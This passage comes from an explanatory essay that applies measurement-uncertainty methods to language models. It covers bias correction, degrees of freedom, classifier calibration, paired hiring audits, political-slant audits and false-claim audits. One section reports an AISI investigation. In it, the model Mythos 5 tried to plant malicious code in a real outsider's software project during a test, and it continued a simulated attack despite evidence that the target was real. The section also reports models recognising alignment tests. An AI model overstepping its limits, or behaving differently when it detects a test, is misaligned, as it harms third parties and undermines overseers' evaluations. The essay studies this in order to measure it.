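where Δu/u is the relative uncertainty of u itself. Someone who thinks their u is reliable to about 25% has ν = ½ × (0.25)⁻² = 8, as if they had made nine observations. The factor for a 95% interval is then 2.31 instead of 1.96. If u is reliable only to 50%, ν falls to 2 and the factor rises to 4.30.

With several components, the effective number of degrees of freedom is

ν_eff = u_c⁴ / Σ (u_i⁴ / ν_i)

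where each u_i now includes its factor c_i. Suppose the voltmeter's 12 µV came from ten readings (ν = 9), and the laboratory trusts the 8.7 µV to within 25% (ν = 8). Then ν_eff is about 16, the 95% factor is 2.12, and the interval is about ±31 µV. Ignoring the doubt about both uncertainties would have made it ±29 µV. The adjustment is small here, but it becomes large when a single component dominates and is little better than a guess.

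### Correcting a known bias

If a laboratory knows that an instrument reads high, it should subtract the excess. The GUM expects corrections for all significant known effects. A correction is itself an estimate, however, so its uncertainty stays in the total. In the notation used earlier, where the average answer ȳ includes a constant error b, one subtracts an estimate b̂:

θ̂ = ȳ − b̂, with u²(θ̂) = s²/n + u²(b̂)

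In an earlier example, 100 answers had a mean of 105 and a standard deviation of 2, while the true value was 100. Suppose an independent check estimates the constant error at 5, with a standard uncertainty of 1. The corrected result is 100. The standard error of the mean is 2/√100, or 0.2, so the combined uncertainty is √(0.2² + 1²), or about 1.02. With 10,000 answers it would only fall to about 1.00, and reducing it further would require a more precise check.

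The uncertainty of a correction is easy to confuse with the bias. Here the bias was 5 and the uncertainty of the correction is 1. The error that remains after the correction is a third quantity. Nobody knows it exactly, and it could be zero even when the uncertainty is large. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), a newer introduction to the subject, describes uncertainty as the doubt about the true value that remains after a measurement.

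Bias often varies across the measurement range. Suppose a thermometer reads 0.2 °C too high at one end of its range, rising linearly to 0.6 °C too high at the other. Ideally, one would correct each reading for its own bias. When that is impractical, JCGM suggest subtracting the average bias, 0.4 °C, from every reading and treating the variation around that average as another component of uncertainty. The variation is evenly spread over ±0.2 °C, so this component is 0.2/√3, or about 0.12 °C.

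Sometimes correcting a known bias isn't practical. For example, an automated instrument on a factory floor may not let its user change the readings. *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias* (Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry, 1997) proposes a way to report such results. Let y be the uncorrected result, δ the known bias, and U = k·u_c the half-width of the interval one would state after correcting the bias. The reported interval then runs from y − (U + δ) to y + (U − δ), with either distance replaced by zero if it would be negative.

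In one of their examples, a machine for measuring 100 mm parts reads 4.0 µm too low. The combined standard uncertainty, including the uncertainty of the bias, is 5.3 µm, so U is 10.6 µm for k = 2. The uncorrected reading y is reported with limits of +14.6 µm and −6.6 µm. Correcting the reading would give the same interval, but with the reported value at its center. The uncorrected interval is wider than the corrected one only if the bias is larger than U.

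Some practitioners had instead been including the bias in the root sum of squares, as though it were another standard uncertainty. Squaring the bias discards its direction, which is known. For a bias of twice the combined uncertainty and k = 2, Phillips and colleagues show that including the bias before multiplying by k makes the supposed 95% interval needlessly wide, so that it contains the true value nearly 100% of the time. If the bias is included after multiplying, the interval contains the true value less than 80% of the time.

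The overlap between biases, like the overlap between uncertainties, should be counted only once. If a second check finds a bias of −2.0 µm, but 30 to 50% of it is probably already in the first figure, Phillips and colleagues subtract the best estimate of the overlap, 40%, and add only −1.2 µm. They treat the uncertainty in the overlap, ±0.2 µm, as a separate component with a rectangular distribution.

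### Is this still measurement?

Colclough, at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, argued in detail in *Two Theories of Experimental Error* (1987) that Type B evaluation passes off judgement as measurement. A particular barometer has one zero error, which doesn't vary, so it isn't obvious what a probability distribution for it would describe. It could describe the errors of all barometers built to the same specification, but then there is no reason to expect those errors to average zero. Or it could express a degree of belief. Bayesian statisticians often start from such a distribution and correct it with data, but Colclough objected that no one collects that data for an uninvestigated systematic error.

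Two systematic errors, each within ±a, could add up to 2a, whereas the root sum of squares of their limits is only 1.41a. If both errors are near the same limit, the true value will be outside the stated range every time anyone repeats the experiment. Colclough therefore recommended adding the limits of systematic errors directly and using the root sum of squares only for random ones.

According to the GUM, both types of evaluation rest on models of what one knows. The JCGM treats probability as a degree of belief, measured by the bets a rational person would accept. On this view, a distribution can describe a fixed but unknown offset, because anyone who has reason to think the offset exists and could matter knows something about its likely size.

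JCGM add that Type A evaluation requires judgement too. If a technician zeroes an instrument once and then takes ten readings, the readings aren't full repetitions of the measurement, because the zeroing happened only once. This can't be detected from the formula for the standard deviation. Even with perfect repetitions, a standard deviation from n observations has a relative uncertainty of about 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is 24% for ten observations and 10% for 50. A careful manufacturer's specification may well be more reliable than such an estimate.

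The 24% figure is a good argument against the view that Type A evaluations are always superior, but it doesn't really address Colclough's objection. More observations will reduce the 24%, whereas a badly judged limit could be wrong by any factor and the calculation wouldn't reveal it. The JCGM avoids the term "confidence interval" for an interval that includes Type B components, because such an interval doesn't meet the term's strict statistical definition. Some metrologists would like firmer foundations. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (2024) mentions proposals to rewrite the GUM in fully Bayesian terms, and *Data-driven Modeling in Metrology* (2024) mentions Boumans's proposal to make Type B evaluation more objective by using validated models.

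Much of the disagreement is about the purpose of stating an uncertainty. Colclough wanted it to be the largest conceivable error, while in the GUM it is a range that probably contains the true value. If two errors are independent and equally likely to be anywhere within ±a, their sum exceeds 1.41a about 9% of the time. The GUM's interval for k = 2 would be ±1.63a, which the sum would exceed about 3% of the time. That rate is acceptable for a laboratory with thousands of instruments, but less so for someone whose instrument is among the 3%. Adding the limits directly gives ±2a, which would cover that instrument too, but someone still has to judge the limits, and Colclough conceded that such judgements are often arbitrary.

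The assumption of independence seems most likely to cause trouble. If two errors have a common cause and their correlation r is 1, the covariance term makes their uncertainties add directly, as Colclough wanted. But the GUM also lets analysts treat a covariance as zero when they have too little information to estimate it. The JCGM now warns against leaving out dependencies without justification, and a lack of information is a poor justification, because errors with a common cause can add up even if no one has measured their correlation.

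## Whether language models meet the assumptions of Type B evaluation

No one seems to have published a procedure for Type B evaluation of a language model's beliefs, so applying the method to them is still a proposal. The closest work may be a blog post by Seryakov, a former CERN particle physicist, about hidden biases in AI evaluations. Seryakov says that physicists call the estimation of systematic errors "an art" because it has no mathematical foundation. That seems fair for finding the errors but too strong for combining uncertainties, for which the GUM has formulas.

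In the analogy, the model is the instrument, its belief is the reading, and the measurand is a fact about the world. The argument for the transfer then needs six premises:

1. The question has a definite true answer.
2. The answer lies on a scale, so an error has a size.
3. Someone can list the sources of error and estimate the effect of each.
4. The background information about the instrument is fairly reliable.
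5. An error found on some questions carries over to others.
6. The instrument behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it.

A kitchen scale satisfies all six. A language model satisfies some of them, for some questions.

### Is there a true answer?

The boiling point of water has a true value once the pressure is specified. It is about 100 °C at sea level and about 93 °C at 2,000 metres, so a question that omits the altitude leaves the answer uncertain by several degrees. Metrologists call this definitional uncertainty. In *Addressing Nonnegligible Model Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Assisted Measurements*, Angrisani, Cacciapuoti and colleagues (2026) point out that the JCGM, in its vocabulary, expects this component to be negligible compared with the other components of uncertainty.

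Definitional uncertainty isn't negligible for the claim that a city's housing policy works. "Works" could mean that the policy lowers rents, adds homes, or does either for only some residents. Two economists who agree on every number could therefore still disagree about the claim, and in that case there is no definite correct answer against which to measure a model's error.

One can often fix a vague question by narrowing it, for example to whether rents rose less than in comparable cities in the two years after the policy. "Comparable" is still vague, but several experts could each choose their own comparison. If their answers range from 1 to 4%, stating the model's error to a tenth of a per cent makes no sense. The question of whether the policy was fair is harder to narrow without changing the subject, and Type B evaluation is of little use there.

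### When the answer is yes or no

An error in the date of the draining of Lake Fucino can be measured in years. Advice like "walk to the car wash" can be wrong, but not by any amount, so we can bound only the probability that it is wrong.

Metrology has no agreed method for such answers. The GUM deals with quantities, apart from one companion document on whether a product meets its tolerances. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, propose an extension to categories with no natural order, such as blood groups. Most of them work at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, and the paper appeared in the journal Metrologia. In their framework, the full statement of uncertainty is a list of probabilities, one for each of the K possible categories. They also compare several ways to reduce the list to a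 single number. One of the simplest is

u = 1 − (K·p̂ − 1)/(K − 1)

where p̂ is the probability of the likeliest category. It is 0 when one category is certain and 1 when all are equally likely. With two categories it becomes u = 2(1 − p̂), or twice the probability of error.

The single number u doesn't show how probability is spread among the less likely categories. Suppose there are six categories and the most likely has a probability of 50%. If the other five have 10% each, u is 0.60. If one of the five has 46% and the other four share the rest equally, u is still 0.60, although the true answer is now almost certainly one of two. Entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0.84 in the first case and 0.50 in the second. Bilson and colleagues therefore recommend using the whole list of probabilities in any further calculation.

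For a language model, the source of the probabilities matters more. In this framework, the classifier supplies them. If they came instead from how often each answer appeared among Jo's 20 car wash answers, p̂ would be 1 and u would be 0.

Even classifiers built for one narrow task can be overconfident, as calculations from the averages reported by Bilson and colleagues show. One of their classifiers labels satellite images of part of Scotland as forest, cropland, grassland or settlement. Its probabilities implied an error rate of about 0.6%, but 1.2% of its labels were wrong. Another detects an irregular heartbeat from wearable sensors. Its probabilities implied an error rate of 14%, but the actual rate was 21%. Some of the mismatch may come from mistakes in the reference labels. The review *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) reports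 that language models can be overconfident or underconfident.

The solution is to estimate the probability from evidence outside the model. If 30% of a model's stable answers to similar questions are wrong, then p̂ is 0.7 and u is 0.6, no matter how often the model repeats the same answer.

Probabilities of error also combine differently from standard uncertainties. Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong because of outdated training data and a 3% chance of being wrong because the model misread the question. If there are no other causes, the total chance of error is at most 8%, whether or not the two are independent. The root sum of squares would give 5.8%, which is too low, so the safe method is to add the probabilities directly, as Colclough's rule does with limits.

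A large set of yes-or-no answers can yield a number, such as a percentage. *Comparing large language models for supervised analysis of students' lab notes* (2024) uses models to estimate the percentage of sentences that have some feature, and works out the systematic uncertainty from 1,242 held-out sentences that a human had coded. Suppose a model flags 90% of the sentences with the feature and 10% of those without it. If 20% of sentences have the feature, the model will flag 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26%. Someone who knows the two rates can work back from 26% to 20%. So the percentage has an ordinary bias that one can correct, even though the individual labels don't. But estimating that bias from human-coded sentences is a statistical comparison, so it is a Type A evaluation, and it assumes the human's coding is correct.

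### Listing the sources of error

Bilson and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty for a trained classifier:

- errors in the training data
- inputs that don't settle which category is right
- the choice of model type
- the fitting of the model's parameters
- errors in the new inputs

The method for their land classifier, a fairly simple statistical model, explicitly accounts for four of the five. The method for the heartbeat detector, a neural network, leaves out the choice of model and doesn't explicitly model errors in the sensor signal.

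Researchers have also listed sources of uncertainty for language models. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) divides uncertainty into input, reasoning, parameter and prediction uncertainty. In *Knowing Your Uncertainty*, a guide for social scientists, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) name opaque training, sensitivity to wording and built-in randomness. But an uncertainty budget needs a size for every entry. Users can estimate the effects of wording and randomness by rewording prompts and resampling, but most can't inspect the training data.

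One can sometimes estimate the effect of a source of error anyway. Suppose a model's training data ended 18 months ago, and someone asks it for the population of a town of 100,000 that grows by between 1% and 3% a year. An answer that was right when the data ended will now be between 1,500 and 4,500 too low. One can add 3,000 as a correction, with a standard uncertainty of 1,500/√3, or about 870. This is a complete Type B evaluation of one effect, made without repeated questions, but it doesn't cover the chance that the model learned the wrong figure.

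The belief that aluminium is the lightest structural metal is a harder case. Even if blogs caused it, nobody could have used them to calculate in advance the probability that the model would get this question wrong.

An evaluator who can't itemise the causes of error can treat the whole model as a single component of uncertainty. Metrologists already do this when a trained model is part of a measurement, for example when it estimates a power plant's output or a battery's charge from other readings. Many such models are deterministic, so repeating the same input reveals no spread in the output. Angrisani, Arpaia and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Measurement Models*, therefore calibrate the model as if it were an instrument. They compare its outputs with reference values, correct the systematic part of the difference, and attach an uncertainty to what remains.

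That earlier method aimed to make the model's uncertainty negligible, which isn't always possible. The 2026 paper by Angrisani and colleagues shows how to include it in the total:

1. Draw M sets of plausible input readings, given the uncertainty of the sensors.
2. Run each set through the trained model.
3. For each output, draw Q values from a distribution that reflects the model's own error, as found in calibration.
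4. Pool the M × Q values. Their mean is the result and their standard deviation is its uncertainty.

A simpler alternative is to combine the sensors' uncertainty and the model's by the root sum of squares. If they are 3 and 4 units, the total is 5 units, and leaving out the model's uncertainty would give 3.

This approach should appeal to people working with language models because it doesn't require explaining the errors. But a language model accepts any text, so its inputs are harder to cover with reference values than those of a battery model, which has a few numerical inputs with known ranges that reference values can cover reasonably well. The method also assumes that a true relationship between inputs and answer exists, and both of the 2026 paper's case studies predict numbers. Angrisani, Arpaia and colleagues (2026) address categories in *Uncertainty Evaluation in classification-based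 ML measurements*, but they describe their work as a first step.

### A system card is not a specification

The manufacturer of the voltmeter in JCGM's example gave a limit on the error in each reading for a stated time since calibration. The closest equivalent for a language model is its system card, a document in which the developer describes the model and its test results. Those results are mostly averages. A user who knows that a model scored 90% on a benchmark can't tell which tenth of the answers is wrong, or put any limit on the error in a particular answer.

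A specification also states the conditions under which it holds. For a language model, the prompt is one of those conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always answered the car wash question correctly with one prompt and always incorrectly with a longer one. Time is another condition. Zhang and colleagues' guide for social scientists cites an experiment in which continual updates to closed models changed the outputs for the same task. Voltmeters also drift over time, but their manufacturers measure the drift and allow for it.

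Some of what developers publish is about as reliable as a specification. A developer is in a position to know the date on which its training data end, and the population example needs little else. Published rates of how often a model makes things up are less reliable, because the developer has a product to sell and chooses the questions, the prompt and the judge.

A model's own confidence needs to be checked against an independent reference, because it comes from the same model whose error is in question. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), which evaluates 80 models, describes methods that estimate this confidence from disagreement between samples, percentages given in the model's output, and hedging words such as "probably".

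A user can treat the developer's figures as rough evidence and, using the GUM's formula for degrees of freedom, widen the interval to account for doubt about them. Testing the model on one's own questions is better where answers are available. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers shouldn't use a model for an application if they can't assess the uncertainty of its outputs there.

### From tested questions to new ones

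If a scale reads 5 g heavy with 400 g of flour on it, it probably reads about 5 g heavy at 500 g, because the same spring and zero setting produce both readings. There is no comparable theory for predicting which questions a language model will answer with similar errors.

Bilson and colleagues note that methods for evaluating the uncertainty of trained models usually assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. For example, they trained a land classifier on pixels from an image taken on 1 June 2020. It mislabelled 1.2% of the other pixels in that year's data, but 5.7% of the pixels in data for the same area exactly one year later.

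With about 170,000 test pixels, a standard 95% interval around the first figure would be only ±0.05 percentage points. The interval should be wider because neighbouring pixels aren't independent, but probably not wide enough to include a jump of 4.5 points. The error rate implied by the classifier's own probabilities rose from 0.6% to 2.3%, which gave some warning but was still less than half the actual rate.

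Applying a measured error rate to a new question is easy to justify when the question is drawn at random from the same collection as the tested ones, because sampling theory covers that case. It is much harder to justify applying an error rate from medical exam questions to advice for a patient who describes symptoms in their own words. The best solution is to test the model on a random sample of the questions it will face. If that's impossible, the uncertainty budget needs a separate component for the change of questions, and past changes like the one in Scotland can suggest its size.

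### Models that recognise a test

A test question may contain signs that it is a test, and a language model can respond to them, whereas a scale weighs a reference weight the same way it weighs a bag of flour.

In July 2026, during a security test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. To find out how common such conduct is, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and read their written reasoning (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI, October 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which was correct because the scenarios were simulated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models in fewer than 10%.

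Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test, meaning a test of whether the model behaves as intended, in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but it identified such a test 45% of the time when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for. It tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the later models also recognised the test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

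These results are about conduct and may matter little for a question about a boiling point, which a model has no obvious reason to answer differently in a test. They matter more for questions about safety or about the model itself. If a model recognises that it is being tested, its answer may not count as a belief, because the conditions aren't ordinary.

Direct questions can also fail to reveal what a model acts on. Järviniemi and colleagues had Mythos 5 resume the original task from a summary of its earlier work. They added to the summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that its target was a real person outside the test. The more evidence they added, the more often the model said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 pieces, it still continued the simulated attack in every sample. So an error rate measured by asking questions may not apply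 when the model works on a long task.

More realistic tests partly solve the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. In 2025, UK AISI built a tool that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models considered whether they were being tested substantially less often with this tool than with the framework it was based on. Another option is to sample answers from real use, where there is no test to recognise.

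Failures in a test are informative even if the model recognised the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating them as important evidence. Successes are weaker evidence. Suppose a model gives 20 wrong answers out of 1,000, and its reasoning mentions a test in 100 of the correct ones. If all 100 would have been wrong in ordinary use, the error rate is 12% instead of 2%. If the model recognised the test in 450 of the correct ones, the same assumption gives an error rate of 47%, and a bound that high is of little use for a yes-or-no question.

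## Bias audits

A bias audit can reveal a constant error even when nobody knows the right answer. The auditor changes one feature of the input that shouldn't matter and measures how the answers change, or looks for a suspected slant. For example, it may be impossible to say whether an applicant deserves an interview, but the decision shouldn't depend on race, so the correct difference between the decisions for two applicants who differ only in race is zero.

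### The paired test

The main design is the paired test. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, trace it to a 2004 experiment on human employers. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés, and those with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. With a language model, the test works like this:

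1. Collect n inputs, such as résumés.
2. Make two versions of each, A and B, that differ in only one feature, such as the name.
3. Give the model both versions and record the difference between its answers, d_i = y_i(A) − y_i(B).
4. Calculate the mean difference d̄ and the standard deviation s of the differences.

The 95% interval for the true mean difference is then

d̄ ± 1.96·s/√n

Suppose a model scores candidates out of 100 and the differences have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 400 pairs, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval is 1.96 × 10/20, or about 1 point. Halving the half-width would take 1,600 pairs.

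Pairing makes the test more precise because résumé quality affects both versions and cancels out. If scores vary between candidates with a standard deviation of 20 points, comparing two separate groups of 400 candidates would give a half-width of 2.8 points instead of 1.

When the answer is yes or no, each difference is 1, 0 or −1, so only pairs with different decisions contribute to the mean. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 of the 24,024 pairs that Gao and colleagues gave it, and only the Black-named one in 443. The mean difference is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. The standard deviation is 24 points, so the half-width of the confidence interval is about 0.3 points.

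### Two audits of hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took 111 résumés of IT workers and changed the names and pronouns to signal race and gender. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, four open-weight models showed gaps of at most about 2 percentage points between the interview rates of Black and White candidates. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Asking for reasoning before the decision removed these gaps, but they came back when the prompt also limited interviews to the top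 10% of candidates.

Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic details changed, and it never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning.

The error bars in Karvonen and Marks's audit are probably too narrow. They average each result over four anti-discrimination instructions and treat the four runs as independent, although all four use the same résumés. If each résumé tends to get the same decision under every instruction, the correct intervals are up to twice as wide. A gap of 11 points would probably still be clear, but one of 2 points might not be. The simple prompts also limited how large a gap could appear, because the open-weight models accepted 86 to 95% of all candidates.

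Gao and colleagues ran a much larger audit, with 24,024 pairs of profiles for each of 14 models, matched to real job postings. They set the temperature to zero and asked for a one-word decision. These are five of their results, with a positive gap meaning that the model favoured White names:

| Model | Callback rate | Gap in points (95% interval) | Pairs with two different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
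| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | 2.3% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names. The other 13 models, all later, either favoured Black names or showed no clear gap.

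### A difference is not a level

Suppose a model overrates every candidate by 20 points, and candidates in one group by another 4. The paired test shows only the 4-point difference. If θ is the correct score, b is the error common to both groups, and δ is the extra error for one of them, the two scores are θ + b + δ and θ + b, and subtracting one from the other leaves δ. The test would also show a 4-point difference if the model rated one group correctly and underrated the other by 4 points.

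In the table, GPT-oss-120b and GPT-5.4 mini have almost the same racial gap, close to zero, but one accepts 13% of candidates and the other 78%. They can't both be right about how many candidates deserve a callback, and the paired test doesn't show which is further off.

A feature can affect individual answers even when the mean difference is near zero. Changing the name changed GPT-oss-120b's decision in nearly 12% of pairs, but the changes went both ways and almost cancelled out. Gemma 4 31B has a larger average gap but changed its decision in only 2% of pairs. Some of these changes may be reactions to particular names rather than to race. Still, the last column of the table is more relevant than the average gap to an applicant who wants to know whether their own name mattered.

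### Political slant and the neutral point

Race should make no difference to a hiring decision, so the audit's target is zero difference between races. The target for political slant is much harder to define.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an audit of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, itself an OpenAI model, graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looked for five kinds of bias, such as covering only one side or presenting a political opinion as the model's own. At worst, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models were least objective when answering charged liberal questions.

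Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so part of any model's score may come from the grading. The scores also measure distance from what OpenAI considers neutral, because the standard of objectivity comes from the rules it publishes for its models.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is closer to a paired test. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite political sides, and a Claude model grades whether the two responses are equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Anthropic's models 94% and 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. This design avoids scoring a single answer for neutrality, but it assumes that both requests deserve equally strong responses. That seems fair for a dispute about values but is less fair when the evidence clearly favours one side, because an accurate model would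 look biased.

Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) goes further and argues that true neutrality is impossible because an answer that looks neutral from one ideological perspective may look biased from another. It proposes eight ways to approximate neutrality.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from both sides of an issue while keeping the two levels of approval equal. They point out that the zero on a political quiz and average public opinion are not neutral just because they are in the middle. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 issues. By their definition, the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal on average, while Grok's did not. They also criticise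 the companies' evaluations as proprietary and opaque, although Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions.

Disagreement about the neutral point limits how precisely slant can be estimated. Suppose a model scores 2 points to the left of zero on some scale, and reasonable people put the neutral point anywhere from zero to 3 points left. The slant is then somewhere between 2 points left and 1 point right, and asking the model more questions won't narrow that range. Comparing two models on the same scale avoids the problem, because the difference between their scores doesn't depend on the neutral point.

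### False claims in the news

The best-known audits of chatbots' answers about the news come from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The journalist Steven Brill and the former Wall Street Journal publisher Gordon Crovitz founded it in 2018 (NewsGuard, 2025). It also sells data for training and safeguarding AI models, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem it measures. Its neutrality is also in dispute. The US Federal Trade Commission investigated it over alleged advertising boycotts of conservative websites. NewsGuard called this retaliation and sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *NewsGuard Sues FTC Over Probe Into Alleged Advertising Boycotts* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that the commission had closed the investigation.

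NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* tests each chatbot on ten false claims that are spreading online. For each claim, the auditors write a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request in the voice of someone who wants to produce misinformation. They record whether the chatbot debunks the claim, repeats it or declines to answer.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims in response to 35% of prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. But the share of non-responses fell from 31% to zero over the same year, so the share of correct debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the prompts that the chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, which is not nearly double. The rate of false claims was still above 28% in January 2026.

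Unlike a paired test, these audits measure the level of error, but only for claims that NewsGuard chose. In June 2025, Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, counted 132 failures, including non-responses, in 330 responses (40%). If the responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±5 points. However, NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported a rate of 25% the next month, and the chatbots probably hadn't improved that much in a month. Talbot and Olson attribute June's high rate to breaking news such as the Israel-Iran war, when reliable reports were scarce. The 330 responses concerned only ten claims, and some claims are much harder than others. If failure rates vary between claims with a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval for ten claims is about ±14 points.

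The choice of questions can matter even more. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated claims from a pro-Kremlin network of websites in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes a test from the following month that used 13 prompts about the same network's claims. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the disinformation. The paper criticises NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and not publishing the full set. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malicious prompts as realistic, and says later replications can differ because debunks have spread in the meantime.

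NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a newer test, which NPR ran with NewsGuard on 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. Six chatbots debunked them about three-quarters of the time. Google objected that such queries are "rare". Even if NewsGuard is right that people do ask such questions, Google's objection matters because a failure rate on false claims picked by an auditor doesn't measure how often ordinary answers about the news are wrong.

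### When an audit finds nothing

It is tempting to conclude from a clean audit that a model's bias is small. That conclusion requires three premises:

1. The audit changed the right feature.
2. The test had enough power, meaning a good chance of detecting a bias large enough to matter.
3. The audit's inputs resemble those of real use.

The first premise is false for many errors in factual beliefs. If a model wrongly answers that aluminium is the lightest structural metal, changing the name of the person who asks would probably produce a difference of zero. Even for demographic bias, someone has to think of the feature to vary. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) automates much of this work by using language models to list protected characteristics and write résumés that vary one of them at a time. That makes it easier to test many features, but a feature missing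 from the list remains untested.

Features can also be hard to isolate. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college alumni group. Models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges, so hiding names doesn't necessarily remove the gap. But Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that colleges also differ in prestige. The gap shrank when they suppressed race-related patterns in the models' internal activity, which is their best evidence that race was responsible.

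The second premise is the easiest to check. With 25 pairs and a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is 2 points. A real difference of 4 points would then reach statistical significance only about half the time, so a null result is weak evidence that there is no difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, an auditor needs enough pairs to make the standard error about 2.8 times smaller than that difference. Reporting the whole interval is more useful than saying there was no significant bias. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Claude 3 Haiku showed no significant racial gap, but its interval extends to 0.73 points in favour of Black names, which is further than the significant gap of 0.61 points for GPT-4o mini.

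The third premise seems the most likely to fail. Gao and colleagues estimated the racial gap of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.37 points, plus or minus 0.36. Karvonen and Marks tested a preview version of the same model with Meta's company description in the prompt and found a gap of at least 6 points. The narrow interval applied to one kind of prompt, and testing more pairs of that kind would not have revealed the effect of a different prompt. A model may also behave differently if it recognises the audit as a test.

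Auditing real traffic deals with this problem. OpenAI applied its grader to a sample of actual ChatGPT responses and estimated that fewer than 0.01% showed signs of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 10% of the political ones were biased.

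### From an audit to a half-width

To use an audit in an uncertainty budget, one needs a half-width a for the effect of the tested feature. If one corrects for the mean difference, a is just the statistical half-width, 1.96·s/√n. If one leaves the difference uncorrected, a cautious choice is the distance from zero to the further end of the interval:

a = |d̄| + 1.96·s/√n

For Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gao and colleagues' prompt, this is 0.37 + 0.36 = 0.73 points. An employer who adds a company description to the prompt shouldn't use that figure, because some combinations of model, context and instruction in Karvonen and Marks' audit produced gaps of up to 15 points. Until the employer has tested its own prompt, 15 points is a more reasonable half-width, which gives a standard uncertainty of 15/√3, or 8.7 points, under the rectangular rule. Since the gaps in that audit all favoured Black candidates,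 the employer could instead assume a gap between 0 and 15 points in that direction, and use a correction of 7.5 points with a half-width of 7.5. Both choices assume that the employer's prompt produces a gap no larger than those in the audit.

An audit of the employer's own prompt would be better. With 1,000 pairs and a standard deviation of 35 points, the statistical half-width would be about 2 points. The audit would still measure only the difference between the two groups, so error in the overall interview rate would need a separate estimate.

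## Comparison with reference answers and held-out ground truth

Estimating the error in a model's answers, such as its overall interview rate, requires correct answers to compare them with. There are two ways to use these correct answers.

In a reference comparison, someone tests the model on questions with trusted answers, such as an exam with a published key, and then judges how far the result applies to other questions. That judgment is a Type B evaluation. Similarly, someone checking a kitchen scale with a calibrated weight can read the weight's value on its certificate, but has to judge whether the scale will have the same error with a bag of flour.

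To obtain held-out ground truth, experts answer a random sample of the questions the model will actually face. A hospital that expects 20,000 questions a year could sample 300 of them. This method is a Type A evaluation of a systematic effect, like weighing a reference weight 15 times. It is the stronger method but costs more because someone has to find the answers.

### Errors in the answer key

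Answer keys contain mistakes too. Let d be the share of questions on which the model disagrees with the key, e the share on which the key is wrong, and t the share on which the model is wrong. Assume that every question has one correct answer. Where the key is right, disagreeing with it is the same as being wrong, so d and t can differ only because of questions where the key is wrong. Therefore
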